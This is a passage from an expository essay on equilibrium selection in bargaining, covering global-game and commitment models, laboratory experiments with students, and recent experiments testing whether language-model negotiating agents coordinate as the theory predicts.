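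The global game removes these equilibria because it links the decision to retreat to the size of the claims. When both players face the same cost, the one who claimed less wins the clash, as Leo did earlier with 0.6 against Ann's 0.7. In that example, the elimination starts at costs between 0.3 and 0.4, where retreating is worthwhile for Ann but not for Leo. It then extends this pattern to costs between 0 and 0.3, where either player might otherwise have been the one to retreat.

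The equilibrium in which both players claim everything disappears even if costs between 0.3 and 0.4 are extremely unlikely, so that the distribution is arbitrarily close to one with only two possible costs. The errors in observing the cost are also essential, since Dutta gives an example in which players who see a continuously distributed cost exactly can still end up in disagreement.

Ruling out breakdown doesn't by itself select a division. Suppose the common cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and about 1, and Ann normally gets 0.7 of the surplus and Leo 0.3. If Leo instead claims y, between 0.3 and 0.7, Ann retreats whenever the cost is less than 1 − y. His expected payoff is then y(1 − y), which is at most 0.25, so he prefers the certain 0.3. Any division that gives each player at least about a quarter is an equilibrium.

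If high costs are rare, commitments seldom bind and the range of equilibrium divisions narrows towards an equal split. Suppose the cost is below 0.1 nine times in ten and almost always above 1 otherwise. Leo can then claim just under 0.7 and get it about 90 per cent of the time, so 0.7/0.3 is no longer an equilibrium. Only divisions between about 0.47/0.53 and 0.53/0.47 remain.

### Commitments that rarely bind

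In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, a buyer and a seller each announce a price and may try to commit to it, but the attempt binds only with a small probability ε. Each player learns whether their own commitment binds, but not whether the other's does. If the prices are incompatible, a bound player has to insist, and a free player may insist or compromise. If both insist, they don't trade. If only one insists, they trade at that player's price, and if both compromise, they trade at a price in between.

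Two identical, risk-neutral players each claim (1 + ε)/2, where ε is the chance that a player is bound. With ε = 0.05, Ann and Leo both claim 0.525 and compromise on 0.5 each when they are free. If Ann is free and insists, she gets 0.525 unless Leo is bound, for an average of 0.95 × 0.525 ≈ 0.499. If she compromises, she gets 0.5 when he is free and 0.475 when he is bound, which gives the same average. If she claimed more than 0.525, Leo would prefer to insist when free, and she would have to give way. The talks fail only when both are bound, which happens once in 400 times.

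The claims match those in a version of Dutta's model in which each player privately learns a cost that is either 0 or prohibitive. That version still allows breakdown, and Dutta doesn't show that every equilibrium has this form. Tatur proves this for small ε, among equilibria in which players don't randomise. If ε is exactly 0, any price acceptable to both sides can be an equilibrium, because the players can agree on it and expect whoever departs from it to give way.

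As ε shrinks, the prices approach an asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. If a compromise splits the difference between the claims, each side's weight is proportional to the probability that its commitment binds. If Ann's commitment binds 2 per cent of the time and Leo's 1 per cent, they claim about 0.673 and 0.340, and in the limit she gets two thirds. Leo is more willing to compromise than Ann because her commitment is more likely to bind.

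The rule for compromising also matters, much as Carlsson's leftover rule does. If the compromise lies 70 per cent of the way towards Leo's claim, Leo gets only 0.3 of the surplus. Ann gives up most of the gap whenever she compromises, so she is more willing to insist, and Leo has to claim less to stop her. Tatur points out that Carlsson's rule divides what is left over when claims are compatible, while this one settles incompatible claims.

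How much a bound player would lose by backing down doesn't affect this limit, as long as the loss is sometimes large enough to rule out backing down. But when intermediate losses are possible, there may also be equilibria in which only one player tries to commit, and in the limit that player gets nothing. Tatur shows that these equilibria disappear if players prefer, other things equal, to avoid haggling.

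Theorists usually follow Nash in starting from fully binding demands and adding noise. Tatur starts from demands that don't bind at all, adds a little commitment, and arrives at the same family of solutions. The model also explains why negotiators open with incompatible demands that they don't expect to get. In 2015 the German union IG Metall asked for a wage rise of 5.5 per cent in Baden-Württemberg, the employers offered 2.2, and they settled on 3.4. But in the model the gap between opening claims narrows as ε falls, so a gap this wide suggests that the commitments were not so weak or that the opening demands served some other purpose.

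### When a clash leads to another round

In all these models, bargaining ends after a single failure to agree. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) lets the players make new demands if both stand firm, though delay lowers their payoffs. A player can retreat from a demand, but the penalty for retreating grows with the amount conceded.

Suppose Ann and Leo normally split the surplus into shares a and l, each round of delay destroys a fraction r of a player's payoff, and retreating by an amount e costs ke. Ann now asks for e more than usual. Giving in costs Leo e + ke and waiting a round costs him rl, so he gives in if (1 + k)e is less than rl. Ann retreats rather than wait if ke is less than ra. Her larger demand therefore succeeds for certain if e is small enough for Leo to give in but too large for her to retreat. A division is possible only if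 neither player can make such a demand, which requires a/k to be at least l/(1 + k) and l/k to be at least a/(1 + k).

With k = 1, Ann's share can lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. With k = 9, it must lie between about 0.47 and 0.53, and as k grows without limit, only the equal split remains. Ann gets two thirds in the limit if conceding a given amount costs her twice as much as it costs Leo, or if she loses half as much as he does from each round of delay.

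This calculation assumes that the players expect the same division in every round. If they can make their plans depend on past demands, many more divisions are possible, some reached only after long delays. Dutta shows that the narrower range returns if the players never follow a plan that both would prefer to renegotiate. That assumption is reasonable for bargainers who know each other well, but less so for strangers.

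The division selected in the limit is the Kalai solution, which gives the players gains in a fixed proportion. It coincides with the Nash bargaining solution when both players value money in proportion to its amount, but otherwise the two differ. If Ann's payoff from a share x is √x, Leo's is 1 − x, and their costs of conceding and of delay are equal in these units, the Kalai solution sets √x = 1 − x and gives Ann about 0.38, while the Nash solution gives her 1/3.

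### Alternating offers between players with similar signals

In these models of commitment, both players know the surplus when they clash. Tsoy (2018), in *Alternating-offer bargaining with the global games information structure*, instead makes the players' values uncertain and sets no deadline for bargaining. A seller and a buyer take turns proposing a price until one of them accepts, and each round of delay slightly reduces both payoffs.

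If the players knew each other's values, Rubinstein's model of alternating offers would have a single outcome. The first offer would be accepted, and the price would approach the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's value as the time between offers shrank. In Tsoy's model, each player instead has a private type between 0 and 1, and the two types differ by at most η. For example, the seller's cost could equal her type and the buyer's value could equal his type plus 0.2. If both types are 0.5, the cost is 0.5 and the value is 0.7. When η is 0.001, each player knows the other's cost or value to within 0.001, so a price of about 0.6 seems the obvious prediction.

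Tsoy first lets the time between offers shrink to zero, and then lets η shrink to zero too. With the limits taken in that order, these two players can agree on any price between 0.5 and 0.7. To see how a price of 0.52 could last, we need to know what stops the seller from proposing 0.6.

The deterrent is the buyer's reaction to an unexpected offer. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what he should believe after an offer that no seller was supposed to make. An equilibrium can therefore specify that he believes it came from the weakest seller he thought possible, whose type is η below his own. This punishment moves his estimate of her cost by no more than 0.002, but its effect spreads from one type to the next until it is severe.

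The process begins with buyers whose types are below η. They conclude that the seller has type 0 and so a cost of 0. The seller doesn't know the buyer's value, and would like to start with a high price and lower it slowly. But when offers are very frequent, a buyer loses almost nothing by waiting for the next, lower price, so she can't sell at a high one. This effect, known as the Coase conjecture, here brings the price down to about 0.1, the midpoint between the lowest cost, 0, and the lowest value, 0.2.

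A seller with a type slightly above 0 thinks she may be facing one of these buyers. She can earn a sure profit by selling to them soon, so she doesn't spend long trying to get more from the others. Buyers with types slightly above η expect to meet such a seller and won't pay much more than 0.1 either. This affects sellers with slightly higher types, and so on. When sellers' costs are above 0.1, the price has to be higher too, but it is only slightly above cost. A buyer with type 0.5 ends up paying no more than about 0.5, and a seller with a cost of 0.5 who makes an unexpected offer earns almost nothing, so she is better off accepting 0.52. This holds however small η is, as long as offers are frequent enough.

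### Why the same contagion has the opposite effect

In the investment game, contagion started from states where one action was dominant and left a single strategy at every signal. In Tsoy's game, it starts only after a player departs from the expected play. If the seller departs, it spreads upwards from the lowest types and leaves her much worse off. If the buyer departs, it spreads downwards from the highest types and leaves him much worse off. Each player therefore has a strong reason to keep to whatever price the other expects, so many different prices can occur in equilibrium.

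Some of these equilibria are efficient. Tsoy divides the types into segments of length √η, and the seller's first offer reveals which segment she is in. Nearly all buyers accept it, and only those near a boundary between segments, who can't be sure which offer to expect, go on to a drawn-out contest. With η = 0.0001 there are 100 segments, and at most about 4 per cent of buyers are near enough to a boundary to reject the first offer. The price in each segment can favour either side.

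Other equilibria waste part of the surplus. In one of them the price approaches the midpoint between cost and value, as it would if the players knew each other's values, but the delay before agreement doesn't vanish. Both sides start with extreme offers and move slowly towards each other, and each type waits until the other side's offer reaches its own midpoint.

Tsoy's broadest result covers the case where costs and values have the same range. In the example above, costs run from 0 to 1 and values from 0.2 to 1.2. A seller with a cost below 0.1 can always make some profit, because every buyer accepts a price just below 0.1. As the smallest possible gain from trade shrinks to zero, the two ranges come to coincide and these sellers lose their guaranteed profit. There are then equilibria in which the players concede so slowly that almost all the gains are lost. If both players also observe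 a public random signal, such as a coin toss, before the talks begin, they can use it to choose between wasteful and efficient equilibria. Every feasible pair of average payoffs in which neither side gets less than zero can then arise in the limit.

### The order of limits

If η shrinks to zero first, while the time between offers stays fixed, the equal split returns. Tsoy derives a lower bound on the prices a seller might accept in any equilibrium. In the example, this bound is the price she would accept if the players knew each other's values, minus ηδ/(1 − δ), where δ is the fraction of a payoff that survives one round of delay. A similar bound limits how much a buyer might pay.

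Suppose each round of delay costs 1 per cent, so that δ = 0.99. If η is 0.0001, the bound lies about 0.01 below the price under full knowledge. If η is 0.001, it lies about 0.1 below, and a seller with a cost of 0.5 might accept a price close to 0.5. If η is 0.0001 but each round of delay costs only 0.1 per cent, the bound is again about 0.1 below. The gap depends on how large the players' uncertainty is compared with the cost of one more round.

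Each step of the contagion covers only a small range of types, so a smaller η means more steps between the lowest type and the one bargaining. The price falls all the way only if those steps take almost no time. Someone who knows only that η and the cost of delay are both small therefore can't tell whether the price will be near 0.6 or could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Two firms that exchange one offer a week and have very similar information are closer to the single-prediction case than two traders who exchange offers every second.

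The result also depends on how the types are related. In a companion paper from 2016, Tsoy gives every pair of types a positive probability, however small, and adds a standard restriction on how beliefs can change. Then the efficient equilibria can no longer approximate the equal split, and a price near the midpoint always comes with delay.

In the investment game, an accurate public signal could bring back several equilibria. In Tsoy's game, public information instead limits the contagion, which can start only from types that have not been publicly ruled out. If it is common knowledge that both types lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the contagion cannot start from 0 or 1, and the price must lie between about 0.55 and 0.65, however frequent the offers are.

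## What people do in experiments

The theory so far describes players who know the model and trust each other to act on it. Economists have tested both mechanisms, noisy payoffs and noisy claims, with students playing for money. The students usually play dozens of rounds, so the experiments are better evidence of what people learn to do in a game than of how two strangers bargain once.

### Private signals and public information

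Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels compared private signals with public information in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), with details in their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001). In groups of 15, 345 students chose between a safe action, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky one, which paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90, and the higher Y was, the fewer people had to choose the risky action for it to pay. In most sessions, it took 10 of the 15 when Y was 40, and 5 when Y was 60. In 13 sessions, everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of it.

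Students made ten choices per round. In about 92 per cent of cases these choices fitted a cutoff, meaning that the student took the risk above some value, played safe below it, and avoided dominated actions. This share was about the same with public and private information. The table gives the average cutoffs in the sessions with the hurdles just described, estimated from the last four rounds at each safe payoff.

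| Safe payoff | Predicted, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

With a safe payoff of 20, students who saw private signals behaved almost exactly as predicted. With a safe payoff of 50, they took the risk at signals 9 points lower than predicted. Students who saw Y itself took the risk at even lower values. The group as a whole would do best if everyone took the risk whenever Y exceeded the safe payoff, so public information moved play towards the efficient outcome.

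Private signals did not make play more predictable than public information in this experiment, and may have made it slightly less so. Groups behaved similarly even when everyone knew Y, although any cutoff between the safe payoff and 76 is then an equilibrium. With a safe payoff of 50, the value of Y at which the risky action began to succeed varied between groups with a standard deviation of 2.2 under public information and 2.8 under private signals. Within a session, the range of Y where some attempts succeeded and others failed was 2.6 points wide on average with public information and 3.7 with private signals.

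A group's history mattered more than its information. With a safe payoff of 20, groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50 succeeded with the risky action at values about 5 points lower than groups that started at 20. Public information lowered the value needed for success by only about 2.5 points.

### Pairs who learn to play safe

Noise made more difference in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007), where 176 students played in pairs for 50 rounds, with a new random opponent each time. The safe action paid X, which was 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. The risky action paid 80 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. Some students knew X, and others had a private signal that narrowed it to two or three neighbouring values. The safe action is dominant when X is 90. With private signals, repeatedly eliminating dominated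 actions from there down leaves only the safe action at every signal after four steps, even when X is 50 and each player would earn 30 more if both chose the risky action.

The students with private signals took about 30 rounds to reach the predicted behaviour. By the end, those with the lowest signal chose the risky action only 12 per cent of the time. Students who knew that X was 50 chose it significantly more often.

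Cabrales and colleagues then cut the loss from every wrong choice to 40 per cent of what it had been. Players still needed to be just as confident in each other to take the risk, and the elimination argument still left only the safe action. But of eight groups with private signals, only four settled on the safe action at the lowest signal. Two settled on the risky one, and two were still divided after 50 rounds.

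If the students had reasoned their way to the solution, the smaller stakes should not have mattered much. Their written comments gave no sign that they had eliminated strategies. They seem to have dropped the risky action after earning nothing from it, and they learned this more slowly when mistakes cost them less money. As Beggs argued, such learning can replace the long chains of reasoning in the theorem, but Cabrales and colleagues show that it doesn't always lead to the same outcome.

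### What happens as signals become more precise

The theorem concerns errors that shrink towards zero. *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (Szkup and Trevino, 2020) varied the size of the errors in an experiment with 202 students at New York University, who played 50 rounds in fixed pairs. The risky action cost 18 and returned θ if it succeeded. It succeeded if both players chose it and θ was above 0, or if θ was at least 100. The computer drew θ from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50.

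The efficient cutoff is 18, where θ just covers the cost. The risk-dominant cutoff is 36, where a 50% chance of getting θ just covers it. The table shows results for the students who weren't asked about their beliefs.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Predicted cutoff | Average observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 |
| 0 (both players see θ) | several equilibria | 21.1 |

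Again almost everyone used a cutoff, including 93 per cent of the students with noisy signals. In theory, players who see θ more precisely rely less on their knowledge that it is usually high, so their cutoff should rise towards 36. The students' cutoffs instead fell towards 18 when the signals were very precise. More than three quarters of those who saw θ exactly put their cutoff at 18. The students thus treated a tiny error much like no error at all, although in the theorem even a tiny error is enough to select a single equilibrium.

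When errors are very small, a player is indifferent at the signal where θ times the probability that the other takes the risk equals 18. A cutoff of 27.4 therefore fits a player who puts that probability at about 66 per cent. Two players who know how the errors are distributed couldn't both put it that high at the same cutoff. In separate sessions, Szkup and Trevino paid students for accurate guesses. The students judged θ well on average, but they overestimated the chance that their partner would take the risk when signals were precise and underestimated it when signals were noisy.

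Heinemann and colleagues found similar optimism. The cutoffs under public information fitted best if each student thought that every other group member would take the risk with a probability of about two thirds, though the researchers chose that number to fit the data. Playing with the same partner throughout doesn't seem to explain the optimism either, since Szkup and Trevino found similar cutoffs with precise signals when partners changed every round. *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people relied too heavily on private information when they played against someone, but not when they faced a similar decision alone.

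These results apply only partly to bargaining. In all three experiments, when there are two equilibria, both players prefer the same one, and optimism about the other player leads towards it. Ann and Leo prefer different equilibria when choosing between 0.7/0.3 and 0.4/0.6, so optimism on both sides leads to a breakdown.

### How often people claim half, and how often claims clash

Feltovich and Swierzbinski, in *The role of strategic uncertainty in games* (2011), studied a demand game in which one player could take an outside option instead of bargaining. Some students could send each other messages first, and others could also sign binding contracts. When players were less uncertain about what the other would do, pairs wasted less of the surplus, players opted out less often, and fewer asked for too little. Uncertainty about the opponent made people cautious, as in the models where each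 player leaves a margin.

*From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 60 students in Berlin played 60 rounds of a game about dividing 100 units. One player, Ann, makes a claim. With a known probability w, the other player, Leo, sees it and can only accept or reject what is left. Otherwise he makes his own claim without seeing hers, and the rules of the demand game apply. A higher w strengthens Ann's position, because when Leo sees her claim, he does better to accept any amount than to get nothing. Of the equilibrium divisions, the risk-dominant one gives Ann 100/(2 − w).

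| Chance that Leo sees Ann's claim | Ann's claim: predicted | Ann's claim: observed | Leo's own claim: predicted | Leo's own claim: observed | Share of unseen claims that clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.6 | 50.3 | 47.4 | 49.5 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 41.2 | 49.0 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 76.9 | 55.7 | 23.1 | 47.8 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 9.1 | 44.9 | 43% |

The most common claim was exactly 50 in both roles at every value of w. Claims moved in the predicted direction, but much less than predicted. The close match in the top row is weak evidence for risk dominance, because anyone who claims half also comes close to 52.6.

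When w was small, nearly everyone claimed half and few pairs failed to agree. When w was large, many students in Ann's role claimed more than half, while most of those in Leo's role still claimed half. About four in ten pairs of unseen claims then clashed (though the figure for w = 0.9 comes from only 49 pairs). An equal split is therefore a good way to avoid disagreement only if each side expects the other to stick to it.

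### When the edge of the feasible set is uncertain

Unlike the two demand games above, the one in *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) included the noise that Nash used to select an equilibrium. The 252 students at the University of Michigan played in groups of 12 and claimed lottery tickets, each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning $10. Paying in lottery tickets should make players risk-neutral. Claims inside the feasible set always succeeded. The probability of success fell smoothly beyond the set's edge and reached zero for claims 10 per cent too large. Both players faced the same probability, as in Nash's smoothed game.

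The researchers chose a lopsided feasible set so that the divisions theorists recommend would be far apart. Equal gains would give each player 4.1 tickets. The Nash solution gives one player 8.4 tickets and the other 2.9. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which keeps the gains in proportion to the most each player could get, gives 6.8 and 3.4. The division with the largest total gives 9.9 and 2.1. Each group first played ten practice games against computer opponents that drifted towards one of these four divisions. The students then played 40 games against each other, with changing partners and roles.

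The practice games led most groups to start near the intended division. But groups that started near equal gains or near the largest total soon moved away. Groups that started near the Nash solution ended, on average, within 0.13 tickets of it.

This is the best laboratory evidence for Nash's argument, but it doesn't show that noise selects a single division. With perfectly divisible claims, the game has one equilibrium, close to the Nash solution. But the students could claim only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, which gives the game twelve equilibria, from 6.3/3.6 to 9.3/2.5. Binmore and colleagues conclude that the groups converged on this set. Those that started at equal gains moved by about 2.6 tickets, although the Nash solution was about 4.5 tickets away, and they seem to have stopped soon after reaching the nearest equilibria. The noise ruled out equal gains, but a group's starting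 point still influenced where it ended.

The students responded to gains so small that real bargainers might be expected to ignore them. In the groups trained on equal gains, a typical player could at first gain about 0.6 tickets by changing a claim, but by the last games only 0.01 tickets, worth a tenth of a cent. A screen display of the expected winnings from each claim helped, but five groups without it behaved in much the same way. Random variation in the claims also seems to have helped. When Binmore and colleagues simulated players who adjusted without any variation, the claims drifted along the edge far more slowly.

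After the last game, the students marked the division they thought fair. The median answer in each group closely followed what its members had ended up claiming, but the link was much weaker across individuals. Only 35 per cent said that people ought to play fair in such a situation, and the others thought it acceptable to use one's bargaining power. The students' sense of fairness seems to have come from the outcome rather than caused it. Everyone played each role about half the time, which made it easier to see an unequal outcome as fair. A student who took 2.9 tickets in one game could expect 8.4 in another, so an unequal division left nobody worse off over the whole session.

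### Telling selection by noise from a norm of equal splits

If Ann and Leo have the same fallback and value money in the same way, a 50/50 split doesn't show why they chose it. Nash's smoothing selects that split, but two people would also choose it if they thought equal shares were fair, or if half were the most obvious number to coordinate on.

Experiments can tell these explanations apart by giving the players unequal disagreement payoffs. Suppose Ann would get 0.4 without a deal and Leo would get 0.1. The Nash solution, which is also the risk-dominant division, then gives Ann 0.65 and Leo 0.35, while an equal-shares norm gives each 0.5. Under the Nash solution, if utility is proportional to the amount received, Ann's share should rise by half of any increase in her own disagreement payoff and fall by half of any increase in Leo's.

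People respond in this direction, but less than the theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, report that both effects were about 0.2 in their 2013 demand game, instead of the predicted 0.5. If students claim half when their fallbacks are equal, Ann would claim only about 0.56 in the example. Both effects rose to about 0.3 in a second version of the experiment, where players could exchange offers freely until time ran out. In a 2007 variant where each player made both an ambitious claim and a fallback claim, the response was about three quarters of the predicted size.

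In their 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 students at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Before each attempt to divide the money, the students spent five minutes turning letters into numbers, and each finished word added £0.15 to their fallback, the amount they would get without a deal. One player in each pair had shorter words, so the fallbacks usually differed. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player's fallback was more than £5. That player would lose money by agreeing to an equal split, so an equal split was not an equilibrium.

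In the demand game, students responded to their fallbacks far less than the theory predicts when neither fallback was above £5. They responded more when one was, but still less than predicted. They also responded more when they had two minutes to exchange offers, but their response roughly matched the theory only when one of them also had a fallback above £5.

People must therefore choose the equal split partly because it serves as a meeting point, since a pure taste for equal shares would not weaken just because players can talk through offers. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because students with a fallback above £5 still claimed too little in the demand game. They may have been cautious because they could not be sure how much the other player would ask for.

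Other studies that Anbarci and Feltovich review suggest that norms matter as well. In a 1982 face-to-face bargaining experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, many pairs split the money equally even though one player could have had considerably more without a deal. No method of choosing among equilibria can explain that, because no equilibrium has a player accepting less than their fallback. The players were not anonymous, so they may have wanted to avoid looking greedy. In a 2001 experiment by Güth and others, proposers chose to keep 85 per cent much less often when the alternative was to keep exactly 50 per cent than when it was 45 or 55. Someone who only disliked inequality would see little difference between 45 and 50, so an exactly equal split has an appeal of its own.

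The experiments with unequal fallbacks test the division that noise is supposed to select, but they contain no deliberate noise. A direct test could use Carlsson's errors and vary the leftover rule. Changing the rule should shift the division if the errors select it, but not if people follow a norm of equal shares or a habit of claiming half. Another test could give Ann a noisier view of Leo's claims than he has of hers, which should give Leo most of the surplus. None of the demand-game experiments described here used either design.

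## Whether AI negotiators would meet the conditions

Companies have begun to let language models buy supplies, agree contracts and settle disputes, so software may soon negotiate on both sides of a deal. Such agents could follow a long elimination argument and respond to gains that people might overlook. For example, if errors of at most 1 per cent affect a $10 million deal, the incentive to move from a 70/30 division towards an equal one may be only $1,000. The selection results also depend on where the uncertainty comes from and what each side knows about the other, and it is less clear that AI agents would meet those conditions.

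### Private signals about payoffs

Few experiments put AI agents in a game with noisy private signals. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, comes closest. It uses thirty copies of DeepSeek R1 as investors in a mutual fund. An investor who redeems a share gets 1, and one who stays gets 2θ minus a loss that grows as more of the others redeem. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is better when θ is above 0.77. Between those values, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both equilibria.

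When the prompt gave the exact value of θ, the agents split in the middle range. At θ = 0.55, some expected the others to choose the efficient outcome and stayed. Others redeemed after giving equal odds to both actions, expecting the safe outcome or planning for the worst case. All thirty received the same prompt, with output randomness set to its minimum.

The researchers then gave each agent a private signal within 0.01 or 0.05 of θ and stated in the prompt how the errors were distributed. The agents now assumed the others would follow a cutoff, and redemptions switched around the global-game prediction of about 0.57. In one round at θ = 0.55 with the larger errors, 16 of the 30 agents redeemed. The formula gives an average of about 22, but the number varies with the signals drawn.

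This is encouraging for the theory, though it covers one model and three runs of each condition. The prompt contained the full payoff formula, and some agents mentioned global games by name in their written reasoning, so the model may have recognised a textbook problem. Similar results from a prompt without the financial story don't rule this out. A negotiating agent would have to work out for itself how its counterpart's estimate might differ from its own. As in the experiments with students, all the investors prefer the same equilibrium, whereas bargainers prefer different ones.

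Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning programs, which start with no knowledge of the payoffs and learn the value of each action by trial and error. After 500,000 rounds of training, these programs switched between redeeming and staying at a θ of about 0.56, even when they observed θ exactly. At that point, an investor who expects each of the others to choose at random is indifferent between the two actions, which the researchers identify with risk dominance. But selection by learning is fragile. When staying paid either 2 or nothing, with the same average as before, the programs redeemed even where staying was the dominant action, because they rarely tried staying again after a few bad outcomes. A program that learned to bargain this way might likewise claim too little after a few failed deals.

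*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of uninsured depositors played by language models withdrew their money, while the Morris–Shin model predicts more than 99 per cent. This result is less informative about private noise, because the depositors influence each other through a social network.

### Copies of the same model

Two copies of one model that read the same documents will tend to make the same mistakes, but shared mistakes alone don't invalidate the elimination argument. Suppose Ann's agent and Leo's agent both overestimate θ in the investment game by the same unknown amount, and each also makes a small error of its own. Each estimate is still as likely to be above the other as below it, so the cutoff is still 1/2. The argument fails when the agents have no separate errors. If both run the same calculation on the same file, and both know this, each knows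 the other's estimate and all the original equilibria are possible again.

Random variation in a model's output cannot replace the private errors. DeepSeek's answers varied when θ was known, but no agent had information that the others lacked, and the variation only made the outcome harder to predict. Agents from different developers may also consult the same price indices and court records, and such public information can bring back several equilibria. Anand and colleagues cite Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), who use a global game to argue that AI systems' reliance on common data could make financial crises more abrupt.

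Copies can also benefit from knowing that they will reason exactly alike, because each can ask which claim would be best if both made it. In the demand game with equal fallbacks, that claim is one half. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reasoning in about 53,000 games. They told each of 13 models that its counterparts were running the same model, and let the copies choose once without communicating. Their score is 1 for the best joint outcome, 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 for the worst joint outcome.

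Most models did well when the copies had to match, but results were much worse when they had to choose different actions. In these cases, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to make the same choice. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to match but prefer different outcomes, Google's small Gemma 4 e4B model scored −0.88. Google's larger Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game, so not all models have this weakness.

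Ann and Leo face the harder kind of problem when the only divisions are 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7, because one of them has to claim high and the other low. The difficulty is different when Ann has the better fallback. Identical reasoning could then lead both agents to the Nash solution or both to an equal split. They would agree, but an outsider could not predict the division without knowing how that model reasons.

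### What models claim in demand games

The experiments with language models in demand games contain no deliberate noise. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on a set of 38 games, including a repeated demand game over 100 tokens. Sixteen of the models played one another and themselves, with five trials per pairing. The other nine, which included the most capable ones, played only against fixed programs, with one trial each.

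When the models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the total. Two models at the top of this range would together ask for slightly more than the total, and two at the bottom would leave more than a third unclaimed. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent, so two of them would typically leave at least 18 per cent unclaimed. A margin that large looks more like politeness than the small precaution the theory predicts. Affonso reports the size and spread of the demands, but not how often the models agreed or how often their play was risk-dominant. Since the players had equal fallbacks, a demand near half would also have fitted a norm of equal shares.

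Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 models divide a dollar over five rounds in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself, with at least four games per pair. They also measured how similarly two models represent the same text internally. They estimate that earnings rise by 14 to 30 per cent as this similarity goes from 0 to 1, depending on the texts used for the comparison. The link remained when they controlled for how far apart the two models' claims were.

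This suggests that agents built alike waste less of a surplus, but earnings don't show how a pair divided it. The players also saw each other's claims and reasoning after every round, so they could learn to coordinate in ways that aren't possible when each player makes a single claim at the same time.

Both games used the rule that unclaimed surplus is lost, but not every test does. In a split game in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and if they claim too many of an item, it is split in proportion to their claims. A larger claim then always brings more, so each agent's best choice in a single round is to claim everything. This equilibrium is unique even without noise, but it is inefficient. Suppose Alice values a hat at 20 and a book at 2, and Bob values them the other way round. If both claim everything,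 each gets 110 points from the hats and books. Each would get 200 if Alice took the hats and Bob took the books.

An agent trained under one rule may therefore make poor claims under another. Carlsson's result requires both sides to know the rule for the leftover and respond to it. A platform can easily inform both sides by publishing the rule, but none of these experiments varied the rule to test whether the models respond to it.

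### Whether the agents share a model of the game

Negotiators from different developers can't assume that the other side reasons as they do. The forum post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a small test in which five models from different developers tried to give the same answer to each of 75 prompts. They often matched on concrete questions, such as naming a European capital, but did worse on open-ended ones. The best model, GPT-5, matched an average of 1.84 of the other four. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 models with people, raises the concern that models and humans may find different choices obvious.

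Updates add to the problem, because a developer that has studied one version of a counterpart can't safely assume that the next will behave the same way. Affonso found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, while its successor GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6 per cent of the time. Claims in the demand game may be more stable, since a model's cooperation rate didn't predict them.

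It is also hard to tell a lack of understanding from a deliberate choice. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) has models play all 144 two-player, two-action games that are distinct when only the ranking of the payoffs matters. Eighteen of them have two equilibria. Where the players prefer different equilibria, the results are only descriptive, because they reflect both a model's competence and its preferred split of the gains. If Ann's agent claims 0.7 and the talks fail, it may have misread the game, or understood it and insisted on 0.7.

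### How certain a developer makes an agent

A developer can choose how an agent treats uncertainty, whereas a human negotiator can't easily decide to be less unsure of the other side. In Andersson and colleagues' model, the less uncertain player gets more.

Suppose each agent treats the other's claim as normally distributed, and each agent's developer sets the standard deviation at either 0.01 or 0.005. Each agent knows both settings and makes its equilibrium claim. The table lists the claim of Ann's agent first and Leo's second.

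| | Leo's agent set to 0.01 | Leo's agent set to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent set to 0.01 | 0.488, 0.488 | 0.07, 0.92 |
| Ann's agent set to 0.005 | 0.92, 0.07 | 0.493, 0.493 |

Each developer does better with the smaller setting, whatever the other does. If both choose it, they split equally again, and each has a reason to cut the setting further. The cuts stop only when the agents act as if they had no doubts, which restores all the game's original equilibria.

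The advantage depends on the other agent knowing about the setting. If Leo's developer secretly switches his agent's setting to 0.005 while Ann's agent keeps claiming 0.488, the best claim for Leo's agent is 0.499, so he gains only about 0.01. He gets 0.92 only if Ann's agent learns of the change, expects a larger claim and lowers its own. Leo's developer would therefore want to advertise the agent's confidence, and Ann's developer would benefit from building an agent that ignores such advertising.

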